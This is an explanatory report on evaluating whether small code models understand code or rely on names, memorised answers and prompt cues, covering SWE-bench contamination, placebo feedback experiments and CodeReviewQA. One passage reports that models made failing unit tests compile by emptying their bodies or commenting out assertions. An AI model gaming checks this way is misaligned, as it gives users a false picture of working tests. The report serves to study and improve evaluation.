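# Telling understanding from pattern matching in small code models

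## What a generation score measures and what counts as understanding code

A code model is a language model trained on large amounts of source code, and people use it mainly to write, complete or repair programs. Researchers usually rank these models by a generation score, which is the share of tasks on which a model's code passes a set of tests or matches a reference answer. On some benchmarks, a model with three billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) scores as well as one ten times its size. A model with a good score can still fail to answer questions about existing code, such as what it returns for a given input, which of two repairs is right, or whether it contains a security flaw.

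A model that scores well on code generation may track what programs do when they run, or it may rely on surface regularities, such as descriptive names, stock templates and solutions from its training data, that usually lead to the right code. Distinguishing between these requires tests on which the two approaches would give different answers.

### How researchers score generated code

The usual method of scoring generated code comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 hand-written Python problems. The model receives the first line of a function and a short English description, and writes the rest. The evaluator then runs the function on hidden unit tests, each of which checks whether a given input produces the expected output. Problems have 7.7 tests on average, and a solution has to pass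 every test for its problem.

Because a model can give a different answer each time, Chen and colleagues report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. To estimate it they draw n samples per problem, count the c samples that pass, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the chance that k samples drawn from the n are all failures. With k = 1 the bracket reduces to c/n, so pass@1 is the average share of single attempts that work. Many studies take only one sample per problem and use the model's most probable token at every step, which makes the answer repeatable. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) is a recent example.

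When no tests exist, evaluators compare the generated text with a reference, as *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) notes. The strictest comparison is exact match, which accepts an answer only if it is identical to the reference. Exact match works well for questions with a single right value, such as the number a function returns, but poorly for whole programs, because the same computation can be written correctly in many ways. Looser measures of overlap are also unreliable. Chen and colleagues found that programs that behaved differently from the reference often overlapped with it more than programs that behaved the same.

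Unit tests have a weakness of their own, which is that a handful of them can miss a bug. When *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced HumanEval+, a version with hundreds of extra tests per problem, pass@1 fell by up to 19.3%. Some of the code that had counted as correct was wrong. More tests are a good remedy for that, but they bear only on whether the code works, and a model can arrive at working code in more than one way. One HumanEval problem asks for this function:

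```python
def incr_list(l):
    return [i + 1 for i in l]
```

The 12-billion-parameter version of Codex, the OpenAI model tested by Chen and colleagues, solved `incr_list` in about 90% of samples. It could have worked out the body from the description and examples in the prompt, inferred it from the name, since "incr" and "list" together nearly describe the solution, or reproduced one of the many near-identical lines in its training data. The tests can't distinguish between these possibilities because they check only the resulting code. On another problem, where a function named only `solution` must sum the odd elements in even positions, the success rate was 17%. That task is also harder, so the gap alone is weak evidence about the effect of names. Measuring the name's effect requires changing the name and keeping everything else the same.

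High scores are no longer rare. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that the top entry on one leaderboard for it had reached 97.00% by September 2026, and that OpenAI had stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026.

A model can score well on code generation and still misjudge code, as two examples in *A Code Comprehension Benchmark for Large Language Models for Code* (Havare, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) illustrate. Codestral-22B has a reported pass@1 of 81.1% on HumanEval. Given a program meant to multiply a matrix's transpose by the matrix and then by the matrix again, it judged the program correct despite a mistake in the line that accumulates the sum. Asked to tidy up a square-root routine without changing its behaviour, it reordered two steps in the loop and broke the routine. These are two anecdotes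 about one mid-sized model, and they give no failure rate. Havare and colleagues attribute the errors to training on next-token prediction, which they think teaches surface patterns without guaranteeing comprehension. The anecdotes are consistent with that explanation but do not establish it.

### Shortcuts

In the second account, the model relies on what machine-learning researchers call a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer on the usual test data but does not determine it. A model that relies on a shortcut fails on inputs where the feature no longer predicts the right answer.

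The best-documented case concerns chest X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on scans from two American hospital systems. At one, 34.2% of scans showed pneumonia, and at the other, 1.2%. They scored the network by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random scan with pneumonia above a random scan without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The network scored 0.931 on new scans from the same two systems and 0.815 on scans from a third. A rule that ranked patients by hospital alone scored 0.861 on the first two systems, and a network could identify which of those two a scan came from more than 99.9% of the time.

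Zech and colleagues then varied the shortcut by assembling training sets with the same overall rate of pneumonia but different splits between the two hospital systems. When the two systems had equal rates, the network did about as well at the third system as at the first two. When the rates differed tenfold, its score improved at the first two systems but not at the third. This is strong evidence that the network was using the hospital to predict pneumonia, although they could not rule out other differences between the sites.

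The first test set was a reasonable one, since the network had never seen its scans. But those scans came from the same hospitals as the training scans, so the link between hospital and illness held there too. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) make this their central point in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They argue that no score can separate a shortcut from the intended rule when the test data come from the same source as the training data. Separating them requires data in which the link no longer holds. They add that rats in mazes and students who cram for exams take similar shortcuts, so the problem is not limited to neural networks.

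### Why code is rich in shortcuts

Programs have many features of this kind because people write them for other people as well as for machines. *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness* (Allamanis, Barr and colleagues, 2017) calls this the naturalness hypothesis, which holds that software is a form of human communication, so large collections of it have statistical patterns like those of ordinary language, and tools can exploit these patterns.

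Code is much more regular than prose. *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (Casalnuovo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) cites measurements in which a simple statistical model needed 3 to 4 fewer bits per token for Java than for English. Each bit is a factor of two, so code is 8 to 16 times more predictable. The gap grew when researchers removed keywords and operators from the code and the corresponding function words from the English, so simple grammar does not explain it. Casalnuovo and colleagues attribute it to preference. `i = i+1` and `i = 1+i` do the same thing, but nearly every programmer writes the first because other programmers expect it.

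Names matter even more. Allamanis and colleagues cite a figure that almost 70% of the characters in source code belong to identifiers, the names programmers choose for variables, functions and the like. With a few technical exceptions, replacing them all consistently would not change what the program computes. Most of the text given to a model therefore has no effect on the program's behaviour, but it is an excellent guide to that behaviour because programmers pick names that describe what the code does.

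Whole algorithms can serve as cues in the same way. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Štorek, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of quicksort, a standard sorting method. A model asked to predict the function's output for an unsorted list can recognise quicksort from its general shape and reply with the sorted list, without tracing the code. The answer is right as long as the quicksort is implemented correctly, but reversing one comparison in the code would make it wrong.

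### When relying on names is a fault

Using names to read code is still reasonable. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), who study models that rely too heavily on names, say that descriptive names are useful by default and that nobody should expect models or people to ignore them. A function called `incr_list` almost always increments a list, and a reader who ignored the name would be slower and probably less accurate.

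Programmers use names to understand code. In *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension*, a review of experiments on programmers, Feitelson (2021) observes that names often supply the main clues to what code is about, and that bad names do real harm. He and a colleague gave programmers six functions from real libraries, either with the original variable names or with the letters a, b, c and so on. For three of the functions the original names saved no significant time, and every mistake that participants made was on a version with the original names. The developers had presumably meant those names to help. In an older study that Feitelson criticises, the code computed a minimum but stored it in a variable called `max`, and the only clue to this was a large starting value. Readers who made mistakes there were dealing with a name that contradicted the code,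 rather than one that carried no information, and an evaluator should not mix the two in one test.

Experience may help readers when names contradict the code. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) reuse data from 50 undergraduates who predicted the output of short functions. Under misleading names, the beginners' accuracy dropped from 34% to 26%, while the most experienced group's rose from 40% to 56%. The rise could easily be noise because so few people were split into three groups, but the data show no sign that the names misled the experienced readers. By contrast, the two strongest small models in the comparison each lost more than ten points.

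A model can sensibly use a name as evidence of what the code does, and the fault lies in still following the name when the code contradicts it.

### A working definition of understanding

"Understanding" is a contested word, and an evaluator needs something to measure. Grounded understanding, in the operational sense, consists of two requirements on a model's answers about a program:

- When the program's behaviour changes, the answer changes to match.
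- When only the program's appearance changes, the answer stays the same.

Given the list 1, 2, 3, the function `incr_list` returns 2, 3, 4. Changing its plus sign to a minus has to change the answer to 0, 1, 2, even though the name still suggests an increment. If the plus sign is restored and the function is renamed `compute_max`, the answer has to be 2, 3, 4 again. *When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) states this second requirement, that renaming must not affect the answer, in nearly these terms, and one of its tests gives the name `compute_max` to a function that adds numbers up.

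Meeting only one of these requirements is weak evidence of understanding, because a model that calls every program correct is perfectly stable under renaming, and a model whose answers shift at every edit will react to every bug. Meeting both is harder because the size of an edit doesn't determine its effect. Renaming can touch every line without changing what the program does, while swapping two arguments in a function call can change the result completely. A model that judges programs by overall resemblance will tend to get both cases wrong.

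The definition covers only questions that the program's behaviour settles, and behaviour often doesn't settle what a program is for. Le, Pham and colleagues report that GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model, recognised a class as the game Minesweeper when the names were intact, but without them could only describe updates to a grid. Some of that loss occurred because the names carried part of the information about the programmer's purpose. The definition also doesn't cover what happens inside the model, and meeting it is a matter of degree, because an evaluator can try only a finite number of edits.

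### Whether it matters how a model gets the answer

Someone who just wants working software could object that if the output is reliably right, it doesn't matter whether it came from analysis or pattern matching. This objection holds for much everyday use. When a model fills in a routine line and a thorough test suite then runs on it, the tests protect the user however the model produced the line.

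A benchmark measures how reliable a model is on code like the code in the benchmark, just as the first X-ray test measured reliability at hospitals like the ones in training. Benchmark programs tend to be short, tidy and well named. Shen and colleagues list kinds of code that are not: poorly named code, anonymised code, code that a tool has reconstructed from a compiled program, and code with deliberately misleading names. Štorek and colleagues add project-specific code, for which the model has no familiar pattern to use, and they point out that a safe function and a vulnerable one often differ by a single line. A model used for code review has to judge these kinds of code, usually without a test suite to check its verdict. An attacker can also choose the names, and can write a function called `sanitize_input` that doesn't sanitise anything.

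### Why small models get special attention

"Small" has no fixed meaning. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) uses it for models that need much less computation than the leading commercial services, and considers which models will run on a developer's laptop with a browser and an editor already open. In this report, "small" means up to about 10 billion parameters, unless a study sets its own limit.

Small code models are attractive for their cost and privacy. *SynConfRoute* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) cites Samsung's ban on generative AI tools after engineers leaked confidential code through ChatGPT. A small model run locally avoids that risk because the code never leaves the machine. The paper recommends Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model that needs about 2 GB of accelerator memory in compressed form. In *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a specialised 7-billion-parameter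 model completed code in 1.3 seconds on average on consumer processors.

A small model can match a much larger one on one benchmark and fall well behind it on another. Thangarajah and colleagues had 29 models fill in missing lines of HumanEval solutions. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B scored 64.7%, almost the same as the 32-billion-parameter model in its family (64.8%) and higher than the 7-billion-parameter one (54.0%). It is hard to attribute the 3B model's lead over the 7B model to better understanding. On a second benchmark, built from competition programs, the 3B model scored 23.1% and the 32B model 32.7% on missing blocks of Python, and 26.0% and 58.6% on missing library calls.

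Developers also train many small models on the outputs of larger ones, a procedure called distillation. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes training the smaller models in a widely used family to match the output probabilities of the larger ones, which took a tenth of the computing time of the full training procedure. Distillation rewards a student model for matching the teacher's answers but doesn't require it to reach them the same way. It can also make a model worse. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026), training the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 only on code solutions from a 120-billion-parameter teacher lowered its scores on two programming benchmarks by 3.25% and 10.02%, which the paper attributes to a mismatch in style. These findings don't establish that distilled models lack understanding. In the comparison with undergraduates by Le and colleagues, the most accurate model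 on unaltered code was a distilled one with 7 billion parameters, and it did better than the students.

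## Ruling out memorised answers and cues in the prompt

A model can score well on code generation without understanding code, either because it saw the problem or its solution in training (contamination) or because something in the prompt reveals the answer. An evaluator should rule out both before testing comprehension. Three controls help: withholding information that the task needs, comparing scores on problems from before and after the model's training, and replacing helpful feedback with a placebo. All three work on a small model without access to its weights. Most published results for the first two come from large commercial models, so the methods apply to small models but the numbers may differ.

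### Withholding information the task needs

For the first control, the evaluator removes information needed to work out the answer from the prompt, then checks whether the model still gives the answer. If it does, it used some information from outside the prompt.

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) applied this to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. Models can normally search the whole project for the fault, but here they were given only the project's name and the text of the report, and had to name one file that the real fix had changed. The projects averaged about 760 Python files, and an answer counted only if the full path was exactly right. Ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic named a correct file for 60% to 76% of the reports, and OpenAI's o3 scored highest.

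That figure alone means little, because bug reports often hint at where the fault is, and 27% of these contained the path. Liang and colleagues therefore ran the same test on 245 reports from seven other popular Python projects, including NumPy and pandas. They report a best score of about 53% on those projects, although their chart shows 55% for o3 and 56% for Claude 4 Opus. When they dropped every report that mentioned a path or an import statement, o3 scored 70% on the benchmark and 47% on the other projects, so explicit hints don't explain the gap.

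They also tried tasks whose answers are harder to guess. In one, they deleted the function that the fix had changed and asked the model to write it again from its name, the bug report and the rest of the file. On the benchmark, 34.9% of the five-token sequences in Claude 4 Opus's answers matched the real function, compared with 13.9% on the other projects. Any correct answer will share some text with the original, so the difference matters more than either number. In another task, they gave the model only the code just before a fix and asked it to continue. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed passage word for word in 31.6% of the benchmark's problems. This is weaker evidence of memorisation, since a changed passage can be a single predictable line and they ran no comparison on other projects.

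Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, repeated the file-naming test with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet on more datasets. They took 500 reports on five other Python projects from BeetleBox and checked the reports by hand for vagueness. SWE-rebench, a growing collection, supplied 109 reports from January 2025 and 50 from September 2025. The researchers also added a second condition, in which the model was given the project's file paths but still no code. The results for Claude 3.5 are below, and those for Claude 3.7 were similar.

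| Source of reports | Report only: all files right | Report only: at least one right | With file list: all files right | With file list: at least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 65% | 73% | 76% | 84% |
| BeetleBox | 12% | 43% | 21% | 69% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 17% | 35% | 43% | 87% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 12% | 34% | 28% | 74% |

The gap is widest for naming every file, but that measure is less trustworthy because the task is harder when a fix touches many files, and Prathifkumar and colleagues don't report how many files the fixes in each dataset touched. Naming at least one file gets easier as that number grows, so scores on this measure should, if anything, be higher for datasets with larger fixes. SWE-bench Verified still leads on it by 30 points or more.

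When the prompt listed the existing files, Claude 3.5 did slightly better on the January 2025 reports than on the benchmark. It could evidently match a report to a file name in both cases, but had lacked information about the files for the newer reports. Prathifkumar and colleagues conclude that the benchmark's tasks were probably in the models' training data. Familiarity with the layout of 12 famous projects would also explain part of the pattern, and an experienced Django developer has the same kind of familiarity with Django.

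Evidence that a model remembers code also doesn't show that it lacks understanding, because it may have both. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had human experts look for signs of recall before a model had access to the code. They found such signs on more than 65% of SWE-bench Verified problems for every model they tested. They then disguised the projects by renaming files, classes and functions and rearranging code near the fault, without changing what the programs did. Pass rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points, with the largest drop in a model that they ran only on the 300 problems with the strongest signs of recall. But all four models kept roughly three quarters or more of their original pass rates. On one disguised Django bug, an agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 but submitted the same fix, so familiarity had shortened its search but wasn't necessary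 for finding the fix. A study of the Linux kernel, covered in a later section, found that contamination gave no advantage.

A negative result is not conclusive either, because a model may have seen an answer and still fail to produce it for one particular prompt. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) therefore describes a more persistent search, in which GPT-5 had 15 turns per problem to try different prompts on another model and draw out details that the prompts had not supplied. When a model's training data are public, an evaluator can search them directly. Prathifkumar and colleagues cite one such search, which found 10.6% of SWE-bench Verified in the training data of the open model StarCoder.

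### What happened to SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the reference fix or exact details of the problem text for at least some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash produced the fix, including the line numbers.

The benchmark had a second fault, which made the first one worse. OpenAI's engineers reviewed 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently and found serious defects in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In some, the hidden tests required a function or parameter name that the description never gave. A programmer could pass such a test by remembering the original fix, but not by understanding the bug alone. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in its written reasoning for one of them it recalled the unstated parameter and roughly which Django release had introduced it.

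A benchmark that passes a contamination check can still be a poor measure. OpenAI at first recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, on which it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken for other reasons, such as tests that were too strict or too lenient.

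The research group Epoch AI now labels the older benchmark "Flawed". Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes a precaution that applies to any repair task. Epoch AI cuts off network access and deletes the project's version history after the bug report. That later history contains the human fix, which a model could copy without having memorised it or understanding the bug.

### Comparing old problems with new ones

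The second control is to test the model on problems that first appeared after its training cutoff, the date when its training data stop. The new problems should come from the same kind of source and pass the same selection rules as the old ones. For a distilled model, the evaluator should use the latest cutoff among the model and its teachers, since a teacher's outputs can pass on newer material. If the score drops sharply on the new problems, memorised answers may have raised the old score.

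Liang and colleagues made a similar comparison using 217 newer reports from the benchmark's own 12 projects. o3 named the right file for 59% of them, against 76% on SWE-bench Verified. (Their text gives a range of 50% to 68% for the ten models on these reports, but their chart shows 43% to 59%.) o3's 59% is close to its 55% on the outside projects, so its advantage on SWE-bench Verified seems to come more from the older reports than from the projects in general. But "newer" mostly means later than the original benchmark, not later than each model's cutoff, so some of these reports could have been in the training data too. If so, the comparison understates the effect of memory.

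The larger difficulty is that new problems may be harder. In the follow-up, both SWE-rebench sets are later than the Claude models' cutoffs, so memory can't explain a difference between them. Yet when given the file list, Claude 3.5 named every file for 43% of the January reports and 28% of the September ones. The September set is small, but this 15-point drop is nearly as large as o3's 17-point drop between old and new reports.

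One remedy is to apply a second control to the new problems. Chen and colleagues disguised the repositories and reasoned that if the disguise made tasks harder in general, it should also lower scores on new problems. GPT-5.4-mini's score fell from 46.8% to 35.6% on SWE-bench Verified, but on 110 problems newer than the model it scored 17.27% with and without the disguise. This supports memory as the explanation for the drop on the older benchmark, but not firmly, because 17.27% is only 19 problems. A proportional drop would have been four or five problems, which chance could easily hide. Another remedy is to run a second model whose cutoff falls after the new problems. If it also scores lower on them than on the older ones, they are probably harder.

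If a model does as well on new problems as on old ones, it did not memorise the new answers, but it may still be filling in familiar templates, because a new problem can require a decades-old algorithm.

### Code that was never public

Testing models on private code avoids the uncertainty about dates. Bekmyradov, Puetz and Bartz-Beielstein (2026), in *LLMs taking shortcuts in test generation*, compared LevelDB, a well-known open-source data store, with SAP HANA, a commercial database whose source code SAP doesn't publish. They asked GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Coder to write unit tests for each. They graded the tests by mutation score, which is the share of small faults deliberately planted in the program, such as a changed comparison, that the tests catch.

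Given only source code, all four models scored 100% on LevelDB, compared with 52.79% for the developers' own tests. The best score on SAP HANA was 10.25%. Adding the files that the code depended on raised the best SAP HANA score to 25.14% but made little difference on LevelDB. Bekmyradov and colleagues take this as a sign that the models already knew LevelDB's structure. They also show a generated test with the same name and nearly the same steps as the original, although it checks for a different result.

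When a test failed to compile, the model received the compiler's error message and tried again, up to ten times. This raised the share of tests that compiled by a factor of two to three, and to as much as 99% for GPT-5 on SAP HANA. But Bekmyradov and colleagues found that the models often got tests to compile by emptying their bodies or commenting out the assertions, the lines that check the program's output. An empty test compiles and runs but never detects a fault, so a higher compilation rate did not necessarily mean better tests. The paper gives no count of these cases, so it does not establish how common they were.

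The contrast between the two systems is very large, but they differ in more than familiarity. The SAP HANA component has 70,678 lines of code, compared with LevelDB's 21,207, and its structure is more complex. The study covered only one SAP HANA component and ran each set-up only twice. The perfect scores on LevelDB are also odd, because Qwen3-Coder's tests ran only 63% of LevelDB's lines. A test can't catch a fault in a line it never runs, so the planted faults that counted must all have been in lines that did run. A low score on private code shows that a public score doesn't transfer, but finding out why needs further testing.

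### Replacing feedback with a placebo

The compiler loop is one version of a common way to use small models. The model writes a program that fails a test, then receives the failed code with an error message and tries again. If the new version passes, that does not show that the model understood the message, because the extra attempt or a change in the prompt's layout may have helped instead.

A placebo can help show whether a model benefits from the content of an error message or only from the extra attempts and the layout of the prompt. The evaluator takes problems that the model has failed and allows the same number of new attempts in every condition. One condition shows the model the real error, another shows text with the same layout but no facts about the error, and a third can show a real error from a different problem. The evaluator then compares the conditions problem by problem,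 counting the problems that the model solved in one condition but not the other. If the model does no better with real errors than with the placebo, the comparison hasn't shown that their content helps.

İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content?*, ran a test of this kind with preregistered comparisons and pass marks. The protocol, PoPE, is for models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters whose original weights stay fixed. In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B had four attempts at each of 40 hard problems. It solved 10 with prompts that a learned controller built from real errors, 12 with the placebo, 8 with errors from other problems, and 7 when the controller did not update during the run. To count as useful, real errors had to lead to at least five more solved problems than the placebo, but they led to two fewer.

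İşcan also tested whether training on the errors would help. One version of the model had a small add-on set of weights trained on 1,964 examples of failed code with the real errors. Another had the same training, but with the errors shuffled among the problems. The version trained on real errors and the untouched model each solved 8 problems, while the version trained on shuffled errors solved 10.

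Each comparison of real errors with a placebo rested on at most 8 problems that one condition solved and the other didn't, and the comparison between the two trained versions rested on only 4. "Solved" meant passing only the visible tests, because İşcan planned to use the hidden tests only if the first stage succeeded. The study therefore did not confirm that error content helps, and İşcan states that it did not show real and placebo feedback to be equivalent either.

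An earlier, larger experiment did find that the content of the errors mattered. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) tested three models in the same size range on 290 pairings of a model with a problem, each chosen because eight earlier attempts had all failed. Solutions had to pass hidden tests as well as visible ones. The models solved a net 15 more problems when given failed code with real error facts than when given the same code with generic bullet points in the same layout, although the result reversed in a small separate sample.

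The same experiment shows why an evaluator needs to compare error feedback with fresh attempts as well as with a placebo. Showing a model its failed code without the error facts worked worse than starting again without the code. Fresh attempts solved 25 problems that this condition missed, and missed 7 that it solved. Adding the real error facts only brought the model level with fresh attempts, at 26 problems each. A developer who saw the model recover after an error message would have credited the message, even though fresh attempts could succeed at about the same rate.

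The placebo itself needs checking. In a pilot for PoPE, the placebo prompt accidentally left out the task description as well as the error. Almost any feedback would have looked useful compared with that prompt. İşcan corrected it before the main run. Length is harder to control, and neither study exactly matched the lengths of the real and placebo text.

A model that does better with the real message than with a good placebo has used something in the message, but it may not have understood the bug. If the message gives the expected output for one input, the model can write that value straight into the program and pass the visible test. Hidden tests with other inputs will catch this.

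## Testing whether a model can recognise the answer it can write

A model that writes the right code for an unfamiliar problem, without hints in the prompt, may still have produced it from surface patterns. One way to check is to pair each code-writing task with multiple-choice questions about the same problem, such as which line needs to change or which of four versions is correct. Because both tests use the same code and the same request, a difference in program difficulty can't explain why a model writes the code well but answers the questions badly.

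Researchers also test human programmers with questions, because people's own reports of understanding are unreliable. *On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies* (Rong, Yadavally and colleagues, 2026) tests language models with the four-option questions from an earlier study of 63 students and professional developers. In 19.3% of cases, undergraduates in that earlier study thought they understood a piece of Java code but answered at most one question about it correctly.

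### How CodeReviewQA turns one task into three questions

*CodeReviewQA* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed test of this kind built from code reviews, in which one programmer comments on another's proposed change before a project accepts it. In the generation task, the model receives a code fragment and a reviewer's comment and has to write the revised fragment. Its answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the developer's actual revision.

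The benchmark has 900 reviews, 100 in each of nine programming languages, from 199 open-source projects. Lin and colleagues kept only 13% of the candidate reviews. They discarded comments that were unclear, that the developer had ignored, or that already contained the new code, which a model could copy.

They then split the work of revising the code into three steps, with a question for each:

- Change type: does the comment ask the developer to add lines, delete lines or modify the code?
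- Location: which of four sets of line numbers has to change?
- Solution: which of four revisions does the comment ask for? This question leaves out the 144 deletions, since nothing remains to be written once the lines are known.

Each later question reveals the correct answers to the earlier ones. The location question states the type of change, and every option in the solution question changes the correct lines. A model that gets the location wrong therefore doesn't lose marks for it again on the solution question. This also makes the solution question easier in one respect than the writing task, where the model has to find the lines to edit.

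One of the paper's examples concerns a Python test file that lists the versions of Python to test against. The fourth line of the fragment builds the list with a loop. The reviewer would rather see the versions written out, and thinks that version 3.11 could be added. The developer made this change:

```python
# before
PYTHON_VERSIONS = [f"3.{v}" for v in range(7, 11)]

# after
PYTHON_VERSIONS = ["3.7", "3.8", "3.9", "3.10", "3.11"]
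```

The right answer to the first question is "modify". The choices for the location question are lines 1, 2, 4 and 6, and the answer is line 4. The comment doesn't include a line number or variable name, so the model has to work out what "these" refers to. The choices for the solution question are four revisions that differ only in the symbol before the new list, which is `>=`, `<=`, `!=` or the correct `=`.

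### Easy and hard distractors

The location question has an easy and a hard version, which differ in how much the options overlap. Lin and colleagues measure overlap by Jaccard similarity, the number of lines two sets share divided by the number of distinct lines in the two sets combined. In one review, the right answer is lines 5, 6 and 8. An easy distractor is lines 1, 2 and 3, which shares no line with the answer. A hard one is lines 3, 5 and 6, which shares two of four distinct lines, for a similarity of 0.5. All the options have the same number of lines, so a model can't use length to pick the answer.

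This distinction has little effect for most reviews, because at least half of the "modify" reviews change a single line, and two different single lines never overlap. The easy and hard versions are therefore much the same, which helps explain why most models score only slightly lower on the hard one.

Lin and colleagues used Codestral-22B to create wrong answers for the solution question. The model found the code element in the right answer that it could least predict, hid it, and filled the gap with alternatives. Lin and colleagues checked by hand that each alternative was wrong. They used the alternatives whose numerical representations in Codestral were least similar to that of the right answer as easy distractors, and the most similar as hard ones.

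Wrong options that are similar by this measure can still be easy to reject. In the `PYTHON_VERSIONS` example, all three wrong options compare a variable that doesn't exist yet, so the program would crash. A model can choose the `=` without reading the reviewer's comment, because Python lists nearly always follow one. In another example, the hard distractors replace the name `iree_artifacts`, which appears in the original code, with `View_DEF`, `develop_weight` and `register_access`, which don't. A model can reject all three by matching names against the original. An evaluator can measure the effect of such cues by removing the reviewer's comment and asking the solution question again, which Lin and colleagues don't report doing. If the score hardly falls, the model didn't need the comment to find the answer.

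The new format makes copying from memory harder. Lin and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B parts of the benchmark's text and had it predict the next five tokens. It was right 40.3% of the time on the original reviews and 25.1% on the multiple-choice version. Some of this drop is expected, because the invented wrong options are hard to predict even for a model trained on everything else. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on a review may still have memorised what the reviewer wanted. The same concern applies to *SWE-QA*, whose 9,072 multiple-choice questions require a model to connect several parts of a project. They come from the 12 Python projects behind SWE-bench, which are familiar to many models.

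### Scores by model size

Lin and colleagues tested 72 models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. They asked each model every question with the options in every possible order (6 orders for three options, 24 for four). They counted a question as correct only if the model chose the right answer in every order. The table gives the results, in percent, for the model with the best generation score in each size class.

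| Size class | Model | Generation | Type | Location, easy | Location, hard | Solution, easy | Solution, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3B | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 30.3 | 77.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 12.2 | 8.0 |
| Up to 9B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 41.0 | 78.6 | 13.8 | 10.7 | 67.6 | 55.2 |
| Up to 16B | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 46.6 | 73.9 | 46.7 | 37.3 | 65.5 | 56.2 |
| Up to 34B | gemma-2-27b | 46.4 | 74.0 | 70.1 | 58.7 | 76.2 | 65.7 |
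| Up to 72B | Llama-3.1-70B | 50.3 | 68.4 | 74.7 | 69.0 | 84.2 | 76.7 |

The generation score rises by 20 points from the smallest class to the largest, while the easy location score rises by 73. The top model in the smallest class was not unusual in scoring low on easy location questions, since 9 of the 18 models in that class scored zero on them.

A model that always answered "modify" to the change-type question would score 80.1%, because that is the right answer for 721 of the 900 reviews. Scores barely vary across the 72 models, and the highest is 79.9%, from the 8.5-billion-parameter codegemma-1.1-7b. A score close to 80% may mean only that the model nearly always picks the most common answer, so the data don't support Lin and colleagues' conclusion that most of the smallest models are already competent at this question.

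Size affects generation and question answering very differently, so some small models match a much larger one on generation but fall far behind on the questions. In other cases the small model is ahead. The table shows one pair of each kind, in percent.

| Model | Generation | Location, easy | Solution, easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 30.3 | 1.8 | 12.2 |
| EXAONE-3.5-32B | 30.4 | 50.7 | 78.8 |
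| gemma-2-9b | 39.0 | 59.2 | 58.8 |
| deepseek-llm-67b | 39.7 | 42.4 | 54.4 |

Judged by generation alone, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and EXAONE-3.5-32B are equally good at acting on a review. The questions separate them by 49 points on location and 67 on solutions. Gemma-2-9b shows that the deficit isn't an inevitable result of small size, since it does better on both questions than a model seven times larger. The larger model in that pair is also seven months older, and training methods improved quickly in that time. (Matching models on generation score has pitfalls of its own, which a later section covers.)

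Models of similar size can differ just as much. Qwen2.5-3B, the general-purpose counterpart of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, had a lower generation score (21.3%) but answered 39.3% of the easy location questions and 55.3% of the easy solution questions correctly. Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, revised only 7.7% of the fragments correctly yet recognised 58.2% of the easy solutions. Either the extra training on code improved Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's writing without improving its comprehension, or it made the model worse at the multiple-choice format itself.

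Since both tests use the same reviews, Lin and colleagues could also check how each model answered the questions about fragments it had revised correctly. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B failed at least one question on 99.6% of these, and Llama-3.1-70B on 49.0%. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had memorised the revisions. That doesn't follow for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, because it also failed at least one question on 99.8% of the fragments it had revised wrongly, so its failures can't be used to identify memorised revisions. Llama-3.1-70B's failure rate was higher, at 76.5%, on fragments it had revised wrongly, so its answers were at least related to whether its revisions were correct.

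### Does writing an answer imply recognising it?

Reading these results as a failure of understanding assumes that a model that can write the right revision should at least be able to pick it out from wrong ones. Lin and colleagues state this assumption for their solution question. It is usually true of people, since most readers can tell a good solution from a bad one more easily than they can write one. Two sets of experiments, mostly on ordinary language, suggest that it is much less true of language models.

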